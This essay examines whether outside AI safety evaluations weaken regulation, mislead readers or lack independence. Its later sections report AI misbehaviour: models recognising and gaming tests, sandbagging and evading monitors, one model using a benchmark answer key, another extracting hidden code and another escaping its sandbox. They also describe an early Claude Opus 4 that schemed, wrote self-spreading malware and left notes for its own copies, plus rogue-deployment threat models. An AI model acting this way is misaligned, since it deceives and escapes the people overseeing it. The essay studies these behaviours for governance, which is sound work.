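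PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* proposes red lines that no model should cross, such as the ability to copy itself or to build more powerful models. PauseAI thinks that preventing deployment is not enough, because a model that can copy itself could escape from a laboratory before its release. It wants a "Pause Button" that would stop development worldwide when evaluations show that a model is approaching dangerous capabilities. Government bodies in several countries are now building tests, and PauseAI believes that using the same tests and agreeing on some red lines would be an important step towards a treaty. It also wants laws that require standardised evaluations.

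This plan uses testing to campaign for a law, which is hard to reconcile with the view that testing must draw effort away from legislation. But the plan keeps the feature of evaluation that Alfour dislikes most, which is that development continues until a test result triggers a pause. A test that underestimated a model's capabilities would therefore delay the pause.

Members of the pause movement disagree about the value of evaluations. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, quoted in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, saw no safety benefit in one evaluation project. She argued that people know too little about frontier AI to interpret scientific findings on their own, so results have to come with recommendations, policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied that experts also use evaluations to keep track of what is happening, so their use isn't limited to advocacy.

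### What would confirm displacement?

Evaluations could displace regulation by diverting resources from campaigns for a law, as Alfour argues, or by reassuring voters and officials so that fewer of them want one.

To confirm that evaluations divert resources, a researcher would need to know what funders and staff would have done otherwise. Grant records might show that a foundation cut its support for advocacy as it began to pay for tests, and interviews might reveal how many evaluators had seriously considered campaigning. The public evidence on funding is much less detailed. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, asked for proposals to improve capability evaluations in February 2025, according to LessWrong's *AI Evaluations* page. PauseAI cites £15 million from the UK institute for research grants on evaluations and alignment, and a €10 million tender from the European Commission.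 *What's the deal with evals*, a forum post, gives one person's impression that funders seemed "particularly enchanted with evals".

These sums show that evaluations attract money, but not where it would otherwise have gone. The British and European money is public, and governments are unlikely to have spent it on lobbying for a ban. Diversion is more plausible for philanthropic money and for people who want to combine technical work with policy. Alfour says evaluations have become the main option for those people.

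Even if Alfour proved diversion, his argument would also require the campaigns that lost out to be effective. This question came up in the discussion of his companion essay, *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*. The evidence offered for ControlAI's approach included briefings for more than 150 British politicians and two debates in the House of Lords. A critic replied that getting 35 members of parliament to sign the group's statement was not good evidence that the approach was working.

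Researchers have tested the reassurance effect directly in other fields. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does private regulation preempt public regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019) found in two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs that companies' announced changes could increase public support for legislation, which fits the idea that such announcements alert people to a problem.

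Neither result necessarily applies to AI, where a company that accepts outside testing has agreed to be examined but may not have changed anything else. A similar experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could describe the same AI industry to two groups of legislators' staff, mention outside evaluations to only one, and compare how strongly each group supports a binding law. Given the environmental findings, researchers could also vary the number of companies described as taking part, since evaluations might reassure staff only when almost all companies do.

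Legal scholars Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, treat evaluation frameworks, along with privacy and alignment techniques, as "mechanisms of legal influence" that companies can use against oversight. Private checks could also openly take over part of a regulator's job. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes growing support for proposals in which the state sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to certify developers in place of a government regulator. Whether that would displace regulation depends on whether the alternative was a stricter public regulator or no regulator at all.

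The public conduct of evaluators is evidence against a simple version of the theory that evaluations displace regulation. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, urged a US Senate subcommittee to act on deceptive AI in September 2026, as he recounts in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*. Some opponents of regulation also see evaluators as a threat. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) portrays them as would-be overseers in a push for sweeping federal rules, and compares them to what the group calls the censorship industry. A group like this would have less reason to attack evaluators if evaluations were clearly reducing demand for regulation. Still, an evaluator can sincerely lobby for a law while its published results lead legislators to think the problem is under control.

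## Does an outside evaluation make a model look safer than the evidence shows?

Testing can reassure people too much only if they read more into a result than the evaluator meant. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 shows how that could happen, because the company published both an outside evaluator's findings and its own one-sentence summary of them.

### How a narrow test becomes an endorsement

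In the opening summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low because the model was well below the ability of Anthropic's human researchers and was speeding up the company's research in line with current trends. Anthropic added that external testing by METR had "produced findings consistent with this assessment".

METR's own account begins on page 40 of a document of more than 200 pages. METR called its assessment preliminary and based it mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had access to the model for ten business days and ran three tests. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on the two that required the most judgement, and METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.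 On the third, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, the model did well enough that METR thought the result was consistent with an above-trend gain in some abilities that matter for AI research. According to a footnote, METR did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Anthropic's sentence is accurate, since METR's overall conclusion fits the company's. But much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who reads only the summary will probably imagine that an outside team tested the model and reached the same answer independently, and will also miss the above-trend result.

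Anthropic's summary of the previous release, Mythos 5, left out something more important. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to its abilities, but did not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR still thought the model was roughly on trend, partly because of a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. Anthropic had concluded that the model was on trend and well below the level of its own engineers, and wrote in its summary that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion".

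Sometimes the evaluator itself concludes more than its tests show. Apollo Research tested GPT-4o on 14 tasks that required reasoning about itself or about other people's beliefs. The model was good at answering questions about others' beliefs but weaker when it had to use such reasoning as an agent. In its 2024 system card, OpenAI reported Apollo's view that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of "catastrophic scheming". That was probably right, but the 14 tasks could not have established it without a good deal of background knowledge about how limited models were at the time.

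A headline has even less room for caveats than a summary, but journalists sometimes include them in the article. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported in 2024 that the institute's results gave only a snapshot of a model's capabilities and did not formally designate it as safe or unsafe.

### What evaluators claim for their own work

METR published a clarification in 2024 because people had mistaken it for an auditor. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. Its staff had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. Nobody formally expected the findings to inform a release, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

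METR was similarly modest about its work on GPT-5 in 2025. When asked about redactions in the public report, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the report was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact" and that the redactions had not affected its conclusions.

When it set out its approach, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) likewise wrote that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It doesn't guarantee that its feedback to companies is accurate, and it takes no responsibility for their release decisions. It calls itself a secondary check, not a regulator. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, which is sensible but leaves outsiders unable to judge how hard the tests were to pass.

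An evaluation can also be out of date by the time the public sees it. METR (2026) wrote its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, but they didn't appear until November. By then METR had published a broader assessment based on much more internal information, and METR referred readers to that assessment instead.

These disclaimers are clear, but they appear mostly on the evaluators' own pages. The favourable sentence is in the company's summary, which far more people are likely to read.

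### How much should a pass reassure anyone?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how trust can exceed the evidence. Suppose 10% of models like the one being tested are dangerous, and the test flags 60% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test misses 40 of the dangerous models and passes 810 of the safe ones, so 850 models pass and 40 of those are dangerous. After a pass, the chance that a model is dangerous is therefore 40/850, or 4.7%. In general:

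P(dangerous | pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance before testing that a model is dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models the test catches, and f is the share of safe models it flags as dangerous.

A reader who thinks the test catches 95% of dangerous models would expect only 5 of them to pass, and would put the chance that a passing model is dangerous at 5/815, or 0.6%. The true risk is nearly eight times as high, and the gap of about four percentage points is the unwarranted trust.

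The pass was still informative because it cut the estimated risk by more than half, so a reader who ignored it and stayed at 10% would also be mistaken. The criticism of outside testing applies only to trust beyond what the result justifies, and in this example the amount of excess trust depends entirely on what the reader believes about s.

Readers have little evidence for estimating s, because evaluators have few models known to be dangerous. Medical researchers, by contrast, can try a new test on patients known to have the disease. The calculation also covers only the danger the test was designed to find. A model that passes a test for help with biological weapons could still be dangerous in some other way.

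### The assumptions behind a pass

Barnett and Thiergart, who want developers to justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, explain that a low score on a stand-in task rules out the real danger only if any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the stand-in. Experts on weapons or hacking may know human attackers' methods well enough to design such a stand-in. Designing one for a model acting on its own is much harder, because the model might find a method that no human would think of.

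Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, because a failure may only reflect poor elicitation. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. With better scaffolding built by another team, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% over several attempts.

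Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle test well enough for misuse by people, because they only have to get more out of a model than an attacker could. A developer can help by giving them a version without safety training or by letting them fine-tune the model. But the evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. When the concern is a model acting on its own, there is no attacker to outdo, and the model might use abilities that testers failed to draw out.

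Safety frameworks also rely on early warning. Developers test for milder "precursor" abilities and assume these will appear well before the dangerous ones, leaving enough time for the next round of tests to catch the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart see no good reason to count on this gap, because a single underlying improvement could produce both kinds of ability at once.

Their claim about upper bounds is too absolute as a guide to belief. The AI Safety Institute described a 2023 test in which an agent planned a phishing attack but could not finish setting up an email account to send it from. Failures like that gave good reason to doubt that the models of the time could run a major cyberattack, and it is hard to imagine a tool that would have made up the difference. But the argument gets stronger as models come close enough to a threshold that modestly better tools could carry them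 over it. METR's failure to find a limit for Mythos 5 is the kind of problem they described.

### From scores to conclusions in the companies' reports

Critics who reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025 argued that the results mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models were safe. They mainly objected that the companies seldom explained how they reached that conclusion from the scores.

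For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. The model did well on the first, which OpenAI described as reaching saturation, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, while describing its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It didn't say what score would have changed that conclusion. Google reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of dangerous science without comparing the results with human performance. The critics objected less to Google's hacking tests because the scores were low enough to suggest safety, even though Google had not stated its thresholds.

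Weak elicitation made some results more reassuring than they should have been. On part of a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one of its Claude Sonnet models, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Google first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

The Sonnet comparison also supports the case for outside testing, because METR's published number showed how low Anthropic's was. An outside evaluator can expose a weak company test by making its own measurement, but may repeat the company's mistakes if it mainly reviews the company's figures.

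Anthropic has since explained more of its reasoning. For Mythos 5.1 it stopped running many of its automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on them. It relied mostly on its staff's experience of working with the model. It also estimated that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85% on one internal test. This answers part of the 2025 criticism, since readers can now see what would change the company's mind. But they cannot rerun a test built from Anthropic's private code and messages, or check its employees' impressions.

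Independent testers can try the public version of a model after its release, but its safeguards may interfere with the tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 DeepLearning.AI article, Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Testers had to decide whether to measure the model alone or the product as customers would use it. The less restricted version, Mythos 5, was not publicly available.

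### When a model recognises the test

Barnett and Thiergart worried in 2024 that a model might notice it was being tested and behave differently. Researchers have now measured this recognition, known as evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the pair correctly 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was in each case the best in its family at this. Because the researchers asked the question directly, the result shows how well models can tell the two apart, not how often they do so unprompted.

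*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic looked for internal signs that a model recognised it was being tested. Anthropic found them on about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations.

Recognition only undermines a result if it changes what the model does. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as:

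ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions, and P_D is how often it occurs in ordinary use. In a hypothetical example, a model's P_T for scheming is 5%, and its developer claims that P_D is at most 10%. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, P_D is 25% and the claim is false. Running the same test more often would not reveal the problem, because every run would have the same bias. The test would still show that the model *can* scheme, because it did so at least once.

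Estimates of how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour vary. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which models behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed their reasoning about being in a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, reports that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. This is only a correlation, and the danger may also be easiest to spot in the episodes that look most like tests. *SayDo* did not find that awareness systematically influenced outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" response to a simulated test, then did the hazardous task anyway.

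Anthropic's evidence is also mixed. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model voiced awareness of being tested much more than earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects". For Mythos 5.2, it judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct for the bias.

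Most of these findings concern how a model chooses to behave, so they apply less directly to capability tests. A model that recognises a hacking test will get a misleadingly low score only if it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging in Mythos 5.1. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Recognising a test can also inflate a score. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

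In the invented example above, suppose that a third of the dangerous models recognise the test and always pass it. The test then catches 40% of dangerous models instead of 60%, and the chance that a model which passes is dangerous rises from 4.7% to 6.9%. A reader unaware of this would still put that chance at 0.6%.

Developers and evaluators have sometimes declined to treat reassuring test results as evidence of safety. Anthropic declined to report full results from tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 might attempt blackmail or murder. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to represent its real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in its preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo thought the model was so aware of the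 testing that Apollo could learn little without substantial further experiments. Six days after publishing its Astra card, OpenAI added a caveat that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Do readers trust the results too much?

In their system cards, companies shorten outside findings in ways that could mislead readers, but the cards do not show what readers believe. METR had to deny that it was an auditor, which suggests that some people had read too much into its work. The AI Security Institute argues that independent testing "supports public confidence" by removing real or perceived conflicts of interest, but offers no measurement of the effect.

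A fairly simple experiment could test whether an outside evaluation makes a model look safer than the evidence shows. Researchers could show people the summary of a system card, with or without the sentence about an outside evaluator, and ask how likely it is that a dangerous model would have passed. They could then compare the answers with the evaluator's own estimate. Customers, investors and legislators might respond differently, so each group would need its own sample. If the sentence moved people's answers closer to the evaluator's estimate, the trust it created would be justified.

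Defenders of outside testing reply that published findings often make companies look worse. An external partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic published the incident in the system card and rated it as low severity. In the same card, METR suspected that Anthropic's employees had overestimated how much an earlier model improved their productivity. METR later disagreed publicly with Anthropic's account of its own risks. Alarming results do little to make people think a model is safe, though they can publicise how powerful it is.

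These examples show that evaluators do not always endorse the models they test. They also give readers more reason to take a good result seriously, because a pass is stronger evidence when a failure would have been made public. In 2023, the public could infer nothing from METR's silence about a model, since its staff had no right to disclose what they found. METR now publishes its summaries itself, but METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the Mythos 5.1 summary before METR approved the final version.

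## Are the evaluators independent enough to report bad news?

Anthropic could edit METR's summary of Mythos 5.1 before the public saw it, and companies have other ways to influence their evaluators. They decide whether to grant access, for how long, and how much the evaluator must keep secret. Some pay for the testing or supply free computing, and some once employed the testers. Alfour raised several of these ties in his essay against evaluations. Some ties make it easier than others to soften a finding, and the safeguards vary, but a tie doesn't prove that anyone has softened one.

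### Access and time

Evaluators can test most unreleased models only with the developers' permission. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, concluded in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that "you have to stay on their good side."

Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they soon reach its limit on requests, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have. Axios named neither these testers nor the companies, so it is unclear how common the worst cases are. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, which suggests that not every tester got so little time.

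A short testing window can distort a finding even if the evaluator isn't afraid of the company. METR's ordinary process takes at least one to two weeks, so a team with four days would have to skip something. If it spends too little time on elicitation, it will usually underestimate what the model can do, which favours the company.

Chan attributed short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to the evaluators' dependence on goodwill. This is convincing for the first two, but benchmarks have also become expensive because more capable models need harder tests, and guaranteed access would not reduce that cost. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian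 and North Korean governments.

Evaluators can at least tell readers what access they had. In a June 2026 summary of its tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. Evaluators can also wait for a release and test the public model without asking permission. METR has seldom done this for its full reports. Of the 15 model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download.

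### Secrecy and the right to publish

METR explained in February 2026 that it sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know about it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may not use private information to comment on companies, and new recruits practise answering awkward questions.

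Companies would be unlikely to share unreleased models without rules like these. But under these rules, fewer colleagues can challenge a lenient reading of the results, and a researcher who sees something alarming cannot mention it informally to anyone outside. METR warns its staff against confirming that they *lack* access to something, because this reveals information by elimination. Outsiders may therefore never learn that a company refused to give METR access.

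Some companies also have a say over what METR publishes, and the terms have varied between projects. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic had a general right to veto the review, according to an appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic didn't use the veto. METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how the model's training differed from its predecessor's, and reported no other redactions. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked it.

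METR published two versions of that review, one written before Anthropic revised its report and one after. The second version drops two criticisms that METR had rated significant and six it had rated minor, and METR lists all eight. Readers can therefore judge whether Anthropic had answered a criticism or METR had simply backed down. METR (2026) did the same in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research.

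METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post on the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. It could freely publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned, as it had for GPT-5, that the evaluation was not robust formal oversight.

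The post still contained bad news. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

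Company influence would be harder to detect in how METR interpreted its findings. METR called the misbehaviour "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch something worse, because a company that notices and reports cheating would probably also notice a model seeking power. It said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to hide it. It also concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This reasoning is sensible, but readers can't tell whether an evaluator that didn't need OpenAI's cooperation would have put it more harshly.

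### The Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained more editorial freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The report assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

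METR's findings were bad news for all four companies. It assessed whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

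None of the four had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But this arrangement had not become the norm, as OpenAI's power over the GPT-5.6 Sol post showed a month later.

The companies controlled the evidence about themselves, because each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR flagged only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and did not note the removal of some details that supported its main claims. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. It is better placed than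 any outsider to judge this, but a regulator with a different question might have needed a detail that METR thought unimportant.

METR also admitted that it had sometimes held back an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. A careful editor would cut such a claim, but if flattering claims didn't have to meet the same standard, the report could be too favourable overall even if every sentence in it were true. METR does not say how it treated flattering claims.

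It also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier for rivals to take part together, but it also protects the company with the weakest safeguards, because customers and officials cannot easily identify it.

METR disclosed these compromises in a footnote and wrote that it stood by its claims and conclusions. One reader commented on METR's summary that the footnote might be the most important part of the report, because the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator".

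### What a silent exit hides

According to the same footnote, any company could leave the exercise without the public hearing about it, provided it left before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore learn only about the companies that stayed.

Suppose ten companies join an exercise like this and four of them have serious weaknesses. After reading their private reports, two of those four leave. The public report then covers eight companies, of which two (25%) have serious weaknesses, compared with 40% of the original ten. The report is accurate and the evaluator has softened nothing, but a reader who takes the eight companies for the whole group will underestimate how common serious weaknesses are.

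The distortion in METR's report was probably small, because the companies that stayed included the leading American developers. Outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. Future absences should be easier to spot, because readers would ask why if METR repeated the exercise without one of the original four.

The option to leave also gives a company leverage during the work. If METR presses too hard for a damaging disclosure, it may lose everything else it hoped to publish about that company. This leverage ended once the company had approved its information, so METR was freer when drawing its overall conclusions than when negotiating over the evidence.

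METR offered the silent exit partly to maintain good working relationships, and some of the four might have refused to take part without it. The terms of the Opus 4.6 review were almost the reverse, because Anthropic could block the text but could not hide that METR was writing it. A veto misleads the public less than a silent exit does, if everyone knows that a review is due.

### Money and free computing

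METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and to disclosing, in each affected assessment, any that remain. METR refuses money from frontier AI companies, as well as donations made by their employees or at those employees' direction. It can afford to refuse this money, as it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

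METR accepts free use of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A company that took offence could therefore disrupt more than one project. METR's present funding would probably cover much of its use of public models. But donations can't buy early access to unreleased models, so the risk of losing that access probably puts more pressure on METR than the risk of losing free use.

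Donors may also prefer certain results. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival. A funder like that might be more interested in alarming results than in unremarkable ones. This would push METR in the opposite direction from the companies, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out.

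Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), rules out fees that depend on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Nobody with a financial interest in a company may work on that company's evaluation. Apollo also turns down work that would lead to its research being misrepresented.

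These rules prevent a company from paying for a particular result, but an unhappy client can still hire someone else next time. METR doesn't have this problem, although a company can stop cooperating with either METR or Apollo Research. Apollo also starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify making it more open. It does this because some findings could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the public can't infer much when Apollo publishes nothing about a model.

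The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need fees or donations. Its staff are civil servants, so they are subject to the government's general rules on declaring interests and on taking outside jobs after they leave. It is more exposed to political pressure, because the government that runs it also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Like METR and Apollo, it relies on companies' cooperation to test models early. It also helps to fund METR, so when the two agree, their findings aren't completely independent.

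### Staff and friendships

The people who evaluate frontier models often used to work for the companies that make them. Barnes did research at OpenAI before she led the team that became METR. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK institute. Critics infer from such careers and from friendships in a small field that evaluators will be lenient with the companies.

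Someone who hopes to work for a company may not want to offend it, and someone who used to work there may trust former colleagues too readily. These ties matter a great deal when reviewers rely on the company's private answers. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. METR initially found a significant gap in the evidence on whether Anthropic's training rewarded the model for seeking power. It lowered the rating to minor after Anthropic privately sent more information, including the results of additional scans of its training tasks. The new information may fully justify this change, but readers cannot see most of it, so they have to trust that knowing people at Anthropic did not make METR easier to persuade.

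Defenders reply that few people have the necessary expertise. People who can get the most out of a frontier model, or find the weak point in a company's account of its training, often learned how at a frontier company or close to one. An evaluator that hired only from outside the industry might miss more bad news than a sympathetic expert would suppress. Good pay can make a future job at a developer less tempting, and METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. But a nonprofit cannot match developers' shares, which at a fast-growing company can be worth far more than a salary.

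Defenders also reply that conduct is better evidence of independence than friendships are, and they can cite several examples from METR's work in 2026. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind several of Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6. Its staff discovered new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor agents at Anthropic and, in October, at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

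This published criticism is stronger evidence than an inference from someone's former employer. It shows that an evaluator can report some bad news, but it cannot show how much the evaluator held back, or which companies left before there was anything to publish. METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about Opus 4.6, that the risk was very low but not negligible. An evaluator anxious to keep its access might criticise the details and accept the conclusion, but an honest evaluator that thought the conclusion was right would do the same.

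The companies' later actions are more informative. Anthropic gave METR material for further reviews after the critical one in March. OpenAI let METR into its offices within about two months of the post on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and later let it attack the company's monitoring systems. So Chan's worry about keeping companies' favour has not come true for criticism this severe. But none of these findings amounted to advice against releasing a model, and a company might react differently to such advice.

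## Have outside evaluations stopped, delayed or changed a release?

After testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research advised Anthropic in 2025 not to deploy that version, either publicly or internally. An evaluator worried about losing access would find this kind of advice the hardest to give. Anthropic released a later version that May. Alfour says he knows of no outside evaluation that has forced a company to block or postpone a model. Whether this case is a counterexample depends on what Anthropic would have done without Apollo's advice.

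In nearly every other case, it is also hard to tell whether an outside evaluation caused the decision. A company may hold a model back because an outsider found a fault, because its own staff found the same fault, or because the product wasn't ready. The public usually learns of the finding and the decision together, from the company. The known cases probably leave out some small changes, such as a week's delay that an evaluator privately persuaded a company to make, but a cancelled launch would be much harder to hide.

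### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo gave the model a goal and put it in situations where deceiving people would help it succeed. The early version deceived and sabotaged more readily than other models Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading malicious software, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but the model schemed so often that Apollo still advised against deployment.

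Anthropic published the advice in the Opus 4 system card. Its own staff had noticed similar behaviour and attributed much of it to the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions from its operator. They had accidentally left out training examples meant to prevent this, and they restored them. In informal comparisons, the final model behaved very differently from the early one on prompts like Apollo's, and Anthropic went ahead with the release.

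Anthropic would probably have made this repair anyway, since its staff already knew about the behaviour and companies routinely replace early versions before a launch. Apollo added independent confirmation that the fault was serious. Repeating Apollo's full test on the finished model would have given stronger evidence that the repair worked than Anthropic's informal comparisons did. The case is at best a partial counterexample to Alfour's claim. Anthropic did not release the version Apollo warned against, but there is little reason to think the warning changed the launch date.

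### The repairs of 2025

In 2025 outside testers had a clearer effect on OpenAI's products. The American institute, CAISI, found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users in a web browser. The flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them quickly. The British institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and reported a series of weaknesses. OpenAI dealt with some of these by changing its software and retraining its filters.

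OpenAI had good reason to fix such flaws once it knew about them, so the outside testing mattered only if its own staff would not have found them as soon. Its staff had already tested these products and missed the flaws, which suggests that the outsiders did make a real difference. But OpenAI gave up very little by accepting the findings, because a repair that takes a few days protects customers and spares the company an embarrassing attack. Cancelling a launch loses money and helps competitors. The institutes were also testing safeguards and security, so the repairs are little evidence of how a company would respond to a worrying capability result.

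### How OpenAI came to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a better test of Alfour's claim because outsiders reported alarming results before the launch. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI delayed Astra after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, though Astra was not involved in the attack. It paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. It also postponed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its protections. The immediate causes were the attack and OpenAI's own assessment that Astra might be Critical.

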